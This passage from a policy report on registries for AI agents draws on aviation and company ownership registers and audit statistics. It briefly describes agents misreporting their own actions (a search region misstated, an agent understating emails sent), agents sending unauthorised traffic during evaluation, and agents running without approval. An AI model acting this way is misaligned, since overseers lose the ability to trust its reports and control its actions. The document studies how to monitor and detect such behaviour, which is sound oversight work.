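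A drop of 15% is less than half the share of records that the FAA considered inaccurate. Many of the other inaccurate records may have needed only a new address. The drop also doesn't prove that the remaining records were right, and some of the aircraft that dropped off the registry may have belonged to owners who missed the deadline.

The FAA's annual survey of aircraft use offers some further evidence, because it draws its sample from the register after removing unsuitable records. The FAA's *Methodology for the 2006 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity (GAP135A) Survey* reports that 83.2% of records remained after this step, and its *Methodology for the 2023 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey* reports 94%. The rules for removing records changed between the two surveys, so these figures only approximate the improvement. The 2006 document also reports that owners' details became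 less accurate after 1978, when the agency stopped asking every owner to confirm them annually.

Since January 2023, U.S. aircraft registrations have lasted seven years. Congress had asked for this only for noncommercial aircraft, but FAA (2022) explains that the agency couldn't separate these from commercial aircraft, since the same aircraft may make a commercial flight one day and a private one the next. The agency projected in 2010 that a seven-year period would produce almost four times as many errors as a three-year one. But renewals take up the registry's time, and the chair of the regulatory committee at NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, welcomed the change as a solution to the registry's backlog (NBAA, 2023). Registries of short-lived agents don't face this trade-off, because software can renew the agents' leases with almost no work.

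### Agents that run for months

For a long-lived agent, a heartbeat shows that the agent is running but not that anyone still wants it to. Its entry therefore needs a second expiry date, which only a person can extend. Few organisations seem to have anything like this. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running without approval, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figures as rough.

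If Ana Ruiz, the purchasing manager, leaves the wholesaler, her agents can keep running. The registry should check its named owners against the staff directory every day. When she leaves, her manager could get two weeks to take over each agent or shut it down, and any agent left after that would pause. agent-axiom's *Handbook for Agent Registry and Inventory Operations* recommends a short weekly review to find problems such as entries without owners and agents marked for retirement whose accounts still work.

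It is harder to notice that an agent's purpose has ended. After the wholesaler signs with its big supplier, the price checker may still produce an accurate report every morning that nobody opens. Technical checks won't catch this. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry that automatically triggers a new evaluation when an agent's last one is too old. That could reveal that the price checker has started misreading prices, but not that the company no longer needs them. A renewal request could include the date someone last opened the agent's reports.

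An owner with forty agents and a monthly deadline will also soon start clicking "renew" without reading the entries. The registry's keeper may fail to check renewals too. AINonline (2013) reported an audit which found that the FAA did not check re-registrations on the US aircraft register against the original records.

The renewal form could leave the purpose blank so that the owner has to write it again instead of just clicking. Somebody who can't say what an agent is for probably shouldn't renew it. The wholesaler could require this every three months for agents that spend money and once a year for those that only read. No agent should be able to renew the second date on its own entry or another agent's.

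Stopping an agent because its owner is on holiday could do harm if the agent pays suppliers, for example. The FAA sends two reminders before a registration expires, and the wholesaler could do the same, with a copy to a deputy. If neither person answers, the wholesaler should pause the agent before retiring it, so that someone who needs it can still restart it.

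## Checking that entries are true: company and ownership registers

An agent can register on time and renew its lease every minute even though its entry describes a job it isn't doing. The UK's company register had a similar problem for most of its history. Registering a company was cheap and quick, and almost nobody checked what people wrote on the forms.

### What Companies House could not check

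If a limited company fails, its owners usually lose only what they invested. In return, the company must publish information about itself through Companies House, the government agency that keeps the UK register. Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced a companies bill in 1856, wanted "not to throw the slightest obstacle in the way of limited companies being formed". He thought obstacles would stop ninety-nine good schemes for every bad one they prevented, and that the courts could deal with dishonest companies later.

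The *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform White Paper* (2022) from BEIS, then the business ministry, quotes Lowe, whose advice Britain was still largely following. In 2020–21 Companies House registered 810,316 companies. Registration cost £12, and the agency processed 99% of applications within 24 hours.

According to the UK government's factsheet *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, the law used to require the registrar to accept any information that was "properly delivered". She had little power to query, correct or remove filings that looked false. Her staff could pursue companies that filed nothing, but they could rarely make a company prove that its filings were true.

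*The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the anti-corruption group Global Witness, described the results. Six people had policed the ownership entries of 4 million companies until the government recently raised the number to 20. Kevin Brewer had registered fake companies with politicians as directors and shareholders, without their knowledge, to expose the lack of checks. A court fined him £12,000. He was the only person the authorities had ever prosecuted for a false company filing.

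### Naming the people behind a company

Since 2016 most UK companies have also had to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Criminals often hide behind companies. Global Witness cites a World Bank study of more than 200 large corruption cases, nearly 70% of which involved companies with anonymous owners.

UK law calls beneficial owners "people with significant control". According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), they may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way. If four partners hold exactly 25% each and none has any other form of control, the company can truthfully state that it has no beneficial owner. Global Witness would abolish the threshold and make companies report exact percentages.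 This would be little extra work for most companies, but one with hundreds of small shareholders would have to list them all.

Chains of holding companies are harder to follow. Suppose a woman owns company A, which owns company B, which owns the furniture wholesaler. The wholesaler can name B as its owner, as long as B publishes its own owners or trades on a recognised stock exchange. B then names A, which names the woman. A false entry for A hides the owner of all three companies. If A is in a country that keeps owners secret, the search usually ends there.

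An owner can also name a nominee on the form in their place. The nominee's name, address and passport may all be genuine, so verifying his identity won't reveal that he takes instructions from the owner.

Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure that ownership information is adequate, accurate and up to date. Since a revision in 2022, "adequate" has meant enough to identify the owners and how they exercise control. "Accurate" means that someone has verified the owners' identity and status against reliable, independent sources. "Up to date" means that changes appear within a reasonable period, such as a month. A nominee's genuine passport therefore doesn't make an entry accurate, because it doesn't establish his status as an owner.

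In December 2018 FATF rated the UK among a small minority of countries with a substantially effective system for preventing the misuse of companies. Global Witness had published its much less positive analysis a few months earlier. Both could be right, since FATF also considers the checks that banks and lawyers make on their customers.

### What Global Witness found in 2018

Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from the charity DataKind UK combined the ownership register as of 1 March 2018 with data on company directors, politicians and countries with secretive company laws. They wrote programs to search for mistakes and suspicious patterns. About 3.6 million companies, or 87%, had named at least one owner. Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* gives the results of a similar analysis a year later.

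| Companies that | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| State that they have no beneficial owner | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| Name a foreign company that probably doesn't qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| Name a person who controls more than 100 companies | Over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| Belong to a circle of companies that appear to control themselves | 328 | 487 |

The circular shareholdings can't be legitimate, because UK law forbids them, but many of the other entries may be. Only 31 people accounted for the 9,000 companies in 2018. One of them, who ran a firm that sets up companies for customers, controlled 997, most of them dormant and probably held for sale.

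A statement that a company has no owner is harder to judge. In April 2018 newspapers reported that a property company had said it had no owner, although Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, and his wife each held more than 25% of it. His spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake. Nobody could have told from the register whether the false statement was a mistake or a lie.

Comparing similar companies was more informative. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% claimed to have no beneficial owner, but at one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies did. Tracing chains of ownership revealed another 46,042 companies that had named an owner but ultimately belonged to companies that claimed to have none.

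Companies House estimated that about 1.5% of companies were breaking the ownership rules, but it was mainly counting those that had filed nothing. Global Witness was right that the true share was probably much higher, though it couldn't say by how much. Global Witness's programs looked for implausible entries, so a criminal who named one convincing nominee for one company would have passed every test.

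The register may still have deterred some criminals. Scottish limited partnerships, a kind of business that had featured in several money-laundering scandals, had to name their owners from June 2017. By the end of that year, people were setting up 80% fewer of them than at the peak in late 2015. But bad publicity may have contributed to the drop, and Global Witness noticed a small rise in similar partnerships that the rule didn't cover.

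Outsiders could do this analysis only because anyone could download the whole register. That has not been possible in much of the EU since a 2022 court ruling against general public access.

### What the reform changed

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made the registrar responsible for the register's accuracy. She can now reject a filing that conflicts with information she already holds, demand evidence for anything on the register, remove more material from it, and exchange data with the police and other authorities. The first of these powers took effect in March 2024.

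Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) says that staff stopped 26,797 suspicious filings from reaching the register in the year to March 2026, up from 10,588 the year before. These included 9,556 applications to form a company, about one for every 85 companies the agency registered. Staff also removed 22,900 inaccurate or misleading documents, and deleted personal details from 77,900 others because the details had been used without the person's consent. These figures don't show how many false entries remain. The rise in stopped filings may be due to better detection, more fraud, or both.

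Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove who they are before they take up the post, and new beneficial owners must do so within 14 days. They do this through a government website or an approved firm, and receive a personal code to attach to each of their roles. Existing directors and owners had a one-year transition, with deadlines that depended on when their company next had to confirm its details.

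Many people waited to give Companies House a verified identity. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55% of directors and 42% of beneficial owners had done so by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that on 11 November, a week before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The remaining 0.5% were in neither group.

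Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments. The number of people verified is lower, because a director of five companies counts five times. The announcement also reports over 75,000 corrections to personal data following the checks. Evidently, many honest people had let their entries become inaccurate and checked them when they had to prove their identity.

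### How much each kind of check can establish

An identity check establishes that a named person exists and, if done properly, that he is the one applying, but not that he owns the company. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that criminals had used social media to find people in one Northern Irish community, paid them for their personal details, and used those details to set up fraudulent companies. Someone willing to sell his details for that purpose may also be willing to complete an identity check.

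The reliability of a check also depends on who carries it out. In *Global Shell Games*, an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted an anonymous company and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity document at all. The experiment tested firms rather than registers, but a register that relies on such firms' checks will have the same gaps. Britain's Companies House says investigators found that three connected firms had helped clients register more than 11,000 companies without proper checks.

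Banks can catch some false entries because they ask their business customers who owns them. EU rules agreed in 2018 require banks, accountants and estate agents, who have seen documents that the registrar hasn't, to report any difference between their information and the ownership register. The rules also suggest marking an entry as disputed until someone resolves the difference. But a customer can give the bank and the register the same false name, and reports help only if somebody acts on them. Global Witness asked Companies House to publish how many reports it received from the public and what came of them, which would let outsiders judge whether reporting works.

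Matching the register with other data is easy once the records share an identifier. The 2018 analysis found 345 companies whose beneficial owner was a disqualified director, but the public register gave only a name and a month and year of birth, so the volunteers often couldn't tell whether two entries described the same person. The new personal codes should make this much easier for Companies House. The agency aimed to compare its records more widely with those of public bodies and private companies by the end of 2026, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*.

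Matching also turns up many innocent cases. One of Global Witness's warning signs was sharing an address with many other companies, and more than 208,000 companies did. Only 2,682 had three or more warning signs, few enough for investigators to work through.

In 2018, false ownership filings carried a penalty of up to two years in prison, but nobody had even been fined. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports that the agency's first prosecutions over identity checks ended in September 2026 with fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. One director had verified her identity about nine months late, shortly before her court appearance. Prosecution probably works on people like her, but a £307 fine would not deter a money launderer.

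The last method is to deny legal effect to transactions by anyone who isn't registered. A foreign company that buys land in the UK can't become its legal owner until it joins the Register of Overseas Entities and reports its beneficial owners. By March 2026 that register held 33,100 entities. Like the rule that clients without an identifier can't trade, this gives people a strong reason to file something, but whether the information is true still depends on the other checks.

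### A US register emptied by its exemptions

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, for a database open to investigators but not to the public. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, such as banks and large companies, many of which already reported to a regulator. FinCEN still expected about 32 million companies to report when the duty began in January 2024. Opponents sued, and courts suspended the duty more than once.

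In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Only certain foreign companies that register to do business in the country must still report, and they don't have to name American owners. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information Americans had already filed.

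The government presented the rule as relief for millions of small business owners, most of whom surely had nothing to hide. But the exemption also covers anyone who wants to stay hidden, since they can form an American company. Investigators can't use what is left of the database to identify the unknown owner of an American shell company, which is the ordinary case.

Congress has not repealed the Act, so a later government could bring the duty back, though FinCEN would have to collect the deleted information again. Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says this is "not necessarily" the end of the duty for domestic companies.

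A registry of agents could empty in the same way. Suppose the wholesaler exempts agents built with an approved tool, to save employees paperwork. If the tool is easy to use, employees will soon build most agents with it, including any they would rather not declare. Before adopting an exemption, the registry's keeper should count the existing entries it would remove and ask how easily other agents could qualify. The keeper should archive entries that become exempt rather than delete them.

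### Who should write an agent's entry

An agent's description of its own task is as unverified as an ownership filing was in 2018. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe a record in which an agent writes down, at each step, what it intends, what it has observed and what it concludes. They acknowledge that the agent may give a neat explanation that doesn't match how it reached a decision, or fill the fields with plausible but meaningless phrases.

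They therefore propose recording the agent's actions separately. One program sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply, another logs each command the agent runs, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. Afterwards, software compares the logs with the agent's own record and calculates a score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the agent left out actions, invented some, or misreported the details. In their example, an agent reports searching the region "Montreal" when its request went to "Ashburn".

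This comparison would catch a chair agent that claimed to have emailed 20 suppliers when it had emailed 50. Vispute and Kadam accept that it can't establish why the agent sent the other 30. They tried the record on a working agent that investigates computer faults, but their evaluation is preliminary, so nobody yet knows how often such comparisons catch a false account.

The parent agent, the platform that runs the agents, and outsiders such as the mail provider each have different information and could also supply parts of an entry.

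| Writer | Can report well | Can't report reliably | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its current step and plan | Whether it has been hijacked | A plausible but false account |
| Its parent | The instruction it gave | What the agent then did | Describing the job as planned |
| The platform | Start, parent, permissions and actions | The purpose of the actions | Missing whatever happens elsewhere |
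| An outside observer | Emails, payments and complaints | Which agent was responsible, and why | Blaming the wrong agent |

The platform should write every field it can observe, because it has the best information and an agent can't easily change what the platform writes. It can fill in the purpose field by copying the parent's instruction. The agent can add progress notes if the registry labels them as the agent's own. Outsiders should be able to dispute an entry but not rewrite it, or a competitor could get the wholesaler's agents shut down with a false complaint.

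Suppose the chair agent's purpose is "find suppliers of office chairs", and its latest note reads "waiting for three quotes". The platform's log lists 50 emails that day, 30 of them to the wholesaler's own customers. Then a customer complains about a strange message. The agent's note may well be true, and nobody would have suspected a problem from it alone. The purchasing manager can compare the log with the agent's purpose and see that she should pause the agent and read the 30 emails.

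Independent records help only if somebody understands them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents under evaluation in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

### Which checks carry over to agents

Some of Global Witness's searches would work on an agent registry with hardly any changes. Software can reject two agents that name each other as parent, or a child that started before its parent. It can also list people named as the owner of unusually many agents. An employee with 400 agents may run the automation team, or may be like a nominee, whose name colleagues enter because the form requires one. Asking the employee what ten of the agents do would probably show which. New owners should also have to accept an agent through their own staff account, so that nobody can add them without their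 knowledge, the way Brewer added the politicians.

Reports from banks also have a close equivalent. The wholesaler's payment company could report a charge from an agent whose entry gives it no budget. The registry would then mark the entry as disputed and block further spending by the agent until a person had looked at the entry.

Refusing to give effect to false entries should work better for agents than for companies. A court may take months to dissolve a company, whereas the wholesaler's software can withdraw an agent's password in seconds. But the software must identify false entries correctly, which is difficult to do at that speed.

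Take the company that starts 6,000 agents an hour, and suppose that 1% of them have a false purpose in their entries. An automatic check catches 90% of the false entries and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. These rates are invented. Each hour the check flags

$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.02 \times 5{,}940 \approx 54 + 119 = 173$$

agents, one every 21 seconds, and only 31% of them deserve it. Nobody could investigate that many. If the company acts only when a second check with the same error rates also flags the agent, and the two checks err independently, it gets about 51 alerts an hour, of which 95% are correct. The price is that about 11 false entries an hour escape instead of 6. The company could therefore pause agents automatically after two flags, and after only one if the agent can spend money.

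### Speed, copying and nobody to fine

A UK company has weeks to report a change of owner, and existing directors had up to a year to prove their identity. An agent that runs for ten minutes will finish before anyone could review its entry, so checks on short-lived agents have to run when the agent starts or while it works, and people can examine only a sample afterwards. However, a platform can record everything an agent does through it, while no registrar can watch a company's real owner instruct a nominee.

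Copying weakens identity checks. A passport check works because a person can't be duplicated. A copy of an agent has the same memory, including any password or secret key stored there, so it can answer every question the original can. This is another reason to record where each agent is running. Copying also makes nominees easier to get. The criminals in Northern Ireland had to find people and pay them, but somebody who wants a hundred harmless-looking agents to hide his role in a scam can create them in minutes.

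Penalties have to fall on people. An agent has no money of its own to pay a fine, and closing it barely affects its principal if an identical one can start a minute later. Even if agents do respond to costs, as Arbel and colleagues argue, a registry can't count on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that naming a responsible person isn't enough, because a record that makes someone answerable creates accountability only if that person's explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

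In September 2026, the court gave the largest of its three fines to a director who had verified his own identity. His offence was failing to take reasonable steps to stop a fellow director from acting while she was unverified. A company could similarly hold the named owner of a root agent responsible for unlisted or falsely described agents beneath it. That would be fair to Ana Ruiz only if the company had given her the means to find and stop those agents.

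## Measuring how many agents the registry misses

Before the wholesaler can hold Ana Ruiz responsible for unlisted agents, somebody has to find out that they exist. A registry with 13 entries looks the same whether the company runs 13 agents or 40, so an auditor needs information from outside the registry to work out its coverage, which is the share of running agents that have an entry.

*Agent Inventory, Registry, and Sprawl Control* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook, warns that a registry becomes a "tidy but partially fictional picture" if nobody checks it against live accounts and activity records.

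### What an auditor would measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What the auditor needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Running agents with an entry, divided by all running agents that need one | An estimate of all running agents |
| Ghost share | Entries marked "running" whose agent has ended, divided by all entries marked "running" | Process records from the servers |
| Wrong owner, wrong parent | Entries with the fault, divided by entries checked | The staff directory and records of what started each agent |
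| Delay | Time from an agent's start to its entry | Start times from the servers |

Auditors should report wrong owners and wrong parents separately. A wrong parent can hide a whole branch of a family of agents from a manager who is trying to stop that family, whereas correcting a wrong owner takes only a few phone calls.

Overall coverage can be high even when the most dangerous agent is missing. For example, 99 of 100 agents may have entries while the missing one holds the payment card. The wholesaler should calculate coverage separately for agents that can spend money or contact outsiders.

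The delay figure has a different weakness, because it includes only agents that eventually got an entry. A registry that never lists its slowest cases will appear quick. The auditor should report the median delay and the slowest 5%, always alongside coverage.

### Comparing the registry with other records

Reconciliation means comparing the registry with an independent source and explaining every difference. A company has several sources to choose from.

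| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bills for AI services and computing | Accounts that use AI more than their listed agents would | Free accounts, employees' own subscriptions, models on the company's own machines |
| Credentials issued | Passwords and tokens that belong to no listed agent | Agents that borrow another agent's password |
| Network records | Traffic to AI companies from unexpected places | Phones on mobile data, and how many agents share a machine |
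| Records from laptops and servers | Agent programs that are running | Anything on another company's servers |

A source is useful only if it is independent of the registry. If the wholesaler issues passwords only to agents with entries, every password will match an entry, however many agents run unregistered. This requirement is still worth having, but the auditor needs another source to check coverage. Bills are a good choice because the AI company writes them for its own purposes.

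Both lists also have to count the same thing. CrowdStrike's 18,000 agents and its customer's 300 approvals were hard to compare for this reason.

Many differences turn out to be harmless. Suppose a large company's registry has 650 entries marked "running", a discovery sweep finds 540 apparent agents, and the identifiers match in 380 cases. An auditor might sort the remaining 270 entries and 160 sweep results like this:

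| Explanation | Registry only | Sweep only | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent under two identifiers | 20 | 20 | Link the records |
| Agent has ended | 50 | – | Close the entry |
| Ordinary program mistaken for an agent | – | 25 | Correct the sweep |
| Small subagent that needs no entry | – | 15 | Nothing |
| Running agent that the sweep missed | 200 | – | Find out why |
| Unlisted agent | – | 100 | Find an owner or stop it |

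After sorting, 600 of the registry's 650 entries are running agents and the other 50, about 8%, are ghosts. The sweep has 500 running agents, 400 of which are also in the registry.

Sorting the differences takes work, and some remain unexplained. About 22,000 employees left the IRS, the US tax agency, in 2025. A government inspector found 1,308 computers and other items still listed as unreturned that November, according to the news site MeriTalk. The IRS later located 714 of them, but 594 were still missing the following April. For the same reason, an agent registry should keep a list of unexplained differences, with a responsible person and a deadline for each.

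### Estimating the agents that neither source found

The two sources include 700 different agents between them, so coverage can't be higher than 600 in 700, or 86%. But some agents may be missing from both. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they missed. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population they caught the first time. Epidemiologists use the same method with lists of patients to test how complete a disease register is.

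Here the registry includes 400 of the 500 agents in the sweep, or 80%. If those 500 are typical, the registry includes 80% of all agents, and the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{600 \times 500}{400} = 750.$$

That leaves about 50 agents that neither source found. Chance alone adds little uncertainty to the estimated total, which has a 95% range of about 731 to 769, and the assumptions behind the estimate matter far more.

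*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out the usual assumptions for estimating a population's size from two lists. One is that the population stays the same while both lists are made. If agents last only ten minutes, the auditor should therefore check each agent found in the sweep against the registry as it stood when the agent was found, rather than against a list printed five minutes earlier.

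The auditor must also match the two lists perfectly. If she failed to recognise 40 of the 400 shared agents, the estimated total would rise to 833 and the estimated coverage would fall to 72%. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, a study in Sierra Leone, had this problem because reported ages and the spelling of names varied so much. It added a second estimate that allowed for missed matches, at a rate it describes as arbitrary. Agents with unique identifiers should be easier to match than patients, as long as both sources record the identifier.

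The method also assumes that every listed agent is real. Sixty entries for nonexistent agents would raise the estimated total from 750 to 825 but leave estimated coverage at 80%, because coverage is calculated only from the agents in the sweep. Ordinary programs misidentified as agents in the sweep are a bigger problem, because they count as unlisted agents and make the coverage estimate too low.

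The last two assumptions are the hardest to meet. At least one list must give every agent the same chance of appearing, and an agent's presence in one list must not affect its chance of appearing in the other.

### When the same agents escape both sources

Agents built with the company's own tools are easy to register and easy to detect. Agents on outside services may escape both the registry and the sweep. Suppose the company really has 1,125 agents, divided as follows:

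| Where the agents run | Agents | In the registry | In the sweep | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office machines | 500 | 475 | 400 | 380 |
| Outside services | 625 | 125 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,125 | 600 | 500 | 400 |

An auditor who has only the last three totals will still estimate 750 agents and 80% coverage, when the true coverage is 53%. If she applies the formula to each group separately, she gets the correct totals of 500 and 625. The 2023 statistics paper recommends dividing the population this way, but the auditor has to guess which divisions matter.

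Dividing the population doesn't help with agents that neither source could ever find, such as those on employees' phones. Adding another 250 of them would leave the last three columns unchanged. *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) has the same limit. Its estimate of how many internet addresses were in use did not cover, for example, a printer behind a firewall that never contacts the internet or answers a signal.

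The work of Zander and colleagues is still a good reason to try capture-recapture on agents. Their sources had recorded 750 million addresses in mid-2014, and they used capture-recapture to estimate a total of 1.1 to 1.2 billion. On small networks where they knew the true number, their estimates were much more accurate than a simple count of observed addresses. They also developed a method that lets several organisations calculate how far their lists overlap without showing one another the addresses. AI companies could use a similar method to compare lists of agents.

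With only two lists, nobody can test whether they are independent, but a third list helps. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three sources of breast cancer cases two at a time and got totals of 958, 814 and 766. The disagreement led to the finding that two of the sources were dependent. Merging those two and comparing the result with the third source gave a total of about 803. The wholesaler could use its AI bills as a third list. But *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that even with extra lists, no method can recover the total if the dependence can't be corrected.

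Estimates of how many cases disease registers miss can vary widely. The preferred estimate in *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* was that a register of 438 cases of ALS, a nerve disease, was missing 18.9% of all cases. Other methods and combinations of sources gave estimates between 15.8% and 35.7%. *Childhood cancer registration in Britain* estimated that the national register was 99% complete, but cautioned that both of its sources might miss children with non-fatal disease whose doctors were not cancer specialists.

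Errors can also make a registry look less complete than it is. *Completeness Evaluation of Adult-Population-Based Cancer Registries*, a systematic review of methods for testing registries, describes a comparison in which all but one version of capture-recapture underestimated completeness. For agents, overestimation seems more likely, because an employee who avoids the registration form will often avoid the monitored laptop too. The auditor should therefore report completeness as "probably no more than 80%" and name the kinds of agent that could not appear in either source.

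### Checking a sample of entries

Wrong owners and parents are easier to measure. The auditor picks entries at random and checks each against the staff directory and the servers' records. Suppose she checks 300 and finds nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of all entries were wrong, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

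She can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of entries are wrong. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of entries checked. If she finds six wrong entries instead, her best estimate is 2%, with a range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

Even if all 300 sampled entries are correct, they can't show how many agents are unlisted, because the sample was drawn from the registry. In the example with 1,125 agents, all 600 entries could be correct while 525 agents had no entry.

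To look for unlisted agents, the auditor has to start from a source other than the registry. Accountants checking a warehouse pick items from the stock list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. Similarly, the wholesaler's auditor could pick 300 payments made by agents and look for each agent's entry in the registry. If she finds every one, unlisted agents probably made fewer than 1% of such payments. This check doesn't cover agents that don't make payments.

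### How government AI inventories have fared

Public auditors have tested several governments' lists of AI systems. US federal inventories list "use cases", the purposes an agency uses AI for, so one entry could cover a single chatbot or a thousand agents. The audits are still useful here because agencies had trouble filling in forms and finding missing entries, as they would with a registry of agents.

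The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty had submitted inventories, with 1,241 use cases in all, and 15 of those 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Thirteen agencies had left required information out of their entries. Nine had listed a total of 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave one project's stage as "FDA approved", which was not one of the options. These faults are in what agencies listed, so the figure of 15 in 20 is of little use for estimating how many systems they left out.

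The inventories have since grown, and the latest, completed in April 2026, has 3,611 use cases. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which implies a starting total of about 2,130 rather than 1,757. Brookings also found that some agencies' entries lack the unique identifiers needed to follow a system from year to year, and that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some required information about risk. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report.

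GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the IRS's AI inventory for missing entries as well as faulty ones. The IRS had 126 active use cases in June 2025, and GAO found faults in 62 entries. The inventory also left out AI tools that contractors supplied for criminal investigations. It had earlier omitted the AI that an outside company, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the officials managing the contract didn't know the company used AI. The IRS had thousands of contract documents that nobody had searched for AI.

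Some entries were also late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot employees who might misuse its systems, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Eleven use cases took a year or more to appear. Staff cuts had led the IRS to suspend its quality reviews, and officials told GAO they would rather have a partial entry than none.

The US Department of Agriculture's inventory relied on staff to report their own AI when asked each year. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) concluded that nobody could verify that the inventory was complete. The inspectors also compared it with the department's security records, which lacked 73 of the 82 operational use cases. The inventory was the fuller list, and by comparing the two the inspectors found AI that was running without the required security approval.

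The Netherlands has something closer to a coverage figure. *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) surveyed 70 government organisations and identified 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. Coverage of the systems that belonged in the register may have been higher, because the 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems no longer in use. But the organisations may not have reported every system.

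A full search can also come too late. In February 2023 criminals used ransomware to attack a US Marshals Service computer system that had bypassed the agency's technology rules for more than ten years. The Justice Department then ordered all its divisions to certify their lists of computer systems, and ten turned out to have unrecorded systems. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026) found that the department had not repeated the exercise since, and that its quarterly checks left out more than 60% of its systems. Only one of the 21 records that the inspectors tested met every requirement, though many of the faults were minor. The inspectors chose the 21 by judgement rather than at random, so the rate can't be applied to all 980 records.

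## Deciding who keeps the registry and who may read it

Government auditors can demand the records they need, but a supplier who gets a strange email from one of the wholesaler's agents can't. If the wholesaler keeps the only registry, the supplier has to take the wholesaler's word about whose agent sent the email. The wholesaler could let somebody else keep the registry, or let outsiders read parts of it. Either would help suppliers and investigators, but more people could then misuse the registry's contents.

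### Four possible keepers

The wholesaler is the obvious keeper because it knows why it started each root agent and who is responsible for it, and it can list agents from several AI companies in one place. But it has reason to leave out agents that nobody approved, and to rewrite an entry after an agent has done harm. A break-in at its registry would mostly hurt the wholesaler and its suppliers.

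The company that hosts the agents can record every agent that starts on its machines, including subagents the wholesaler doesn't know about. Google Cloud's *使用自动注册*, a page of instructions for customers, describes such a registry. Agents on some of Google's services are registered automatically, others need a setting when the customer deploys them, and customers have to register agents hosted elsewhere by hand. But a host may want to hide incidents that would embarrass it. It also learns a lot about the business of its customers, some of whom may be its competitors, and a break-in could expose all of its customers at once.

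An independent third party has no agents of its own to hide, but it knows only what others report to it. It also has reason to keep quiet about its own failures. In July 2011 DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, discovered that an intruder had issued false certificates in its name but did not warn the public. By the time the news came out in late August, somebody had used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. An intruder in a registry of agents could likewise issue identifiers that make the intruder's agents look like the wholesaler's.

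A government can make registration compulsory and compare entries with tax and company records. But it may want to hide its own agents, and the US inventories of government AI leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A new government can also drop the requirement, as happened with the American ownership database. A break-in to government records can also affect millions of people. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, who had no choice about where the government kept those records.

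| Keeper | Sees best | Has reason to hide | What a break-in exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Purposes and responsible staff | Unapproved agents and its own mistakes | One company's agents |
| Platform or host | Starts, parents and actions on its own machines | Incidents and faults in its product | All its customers' agents |
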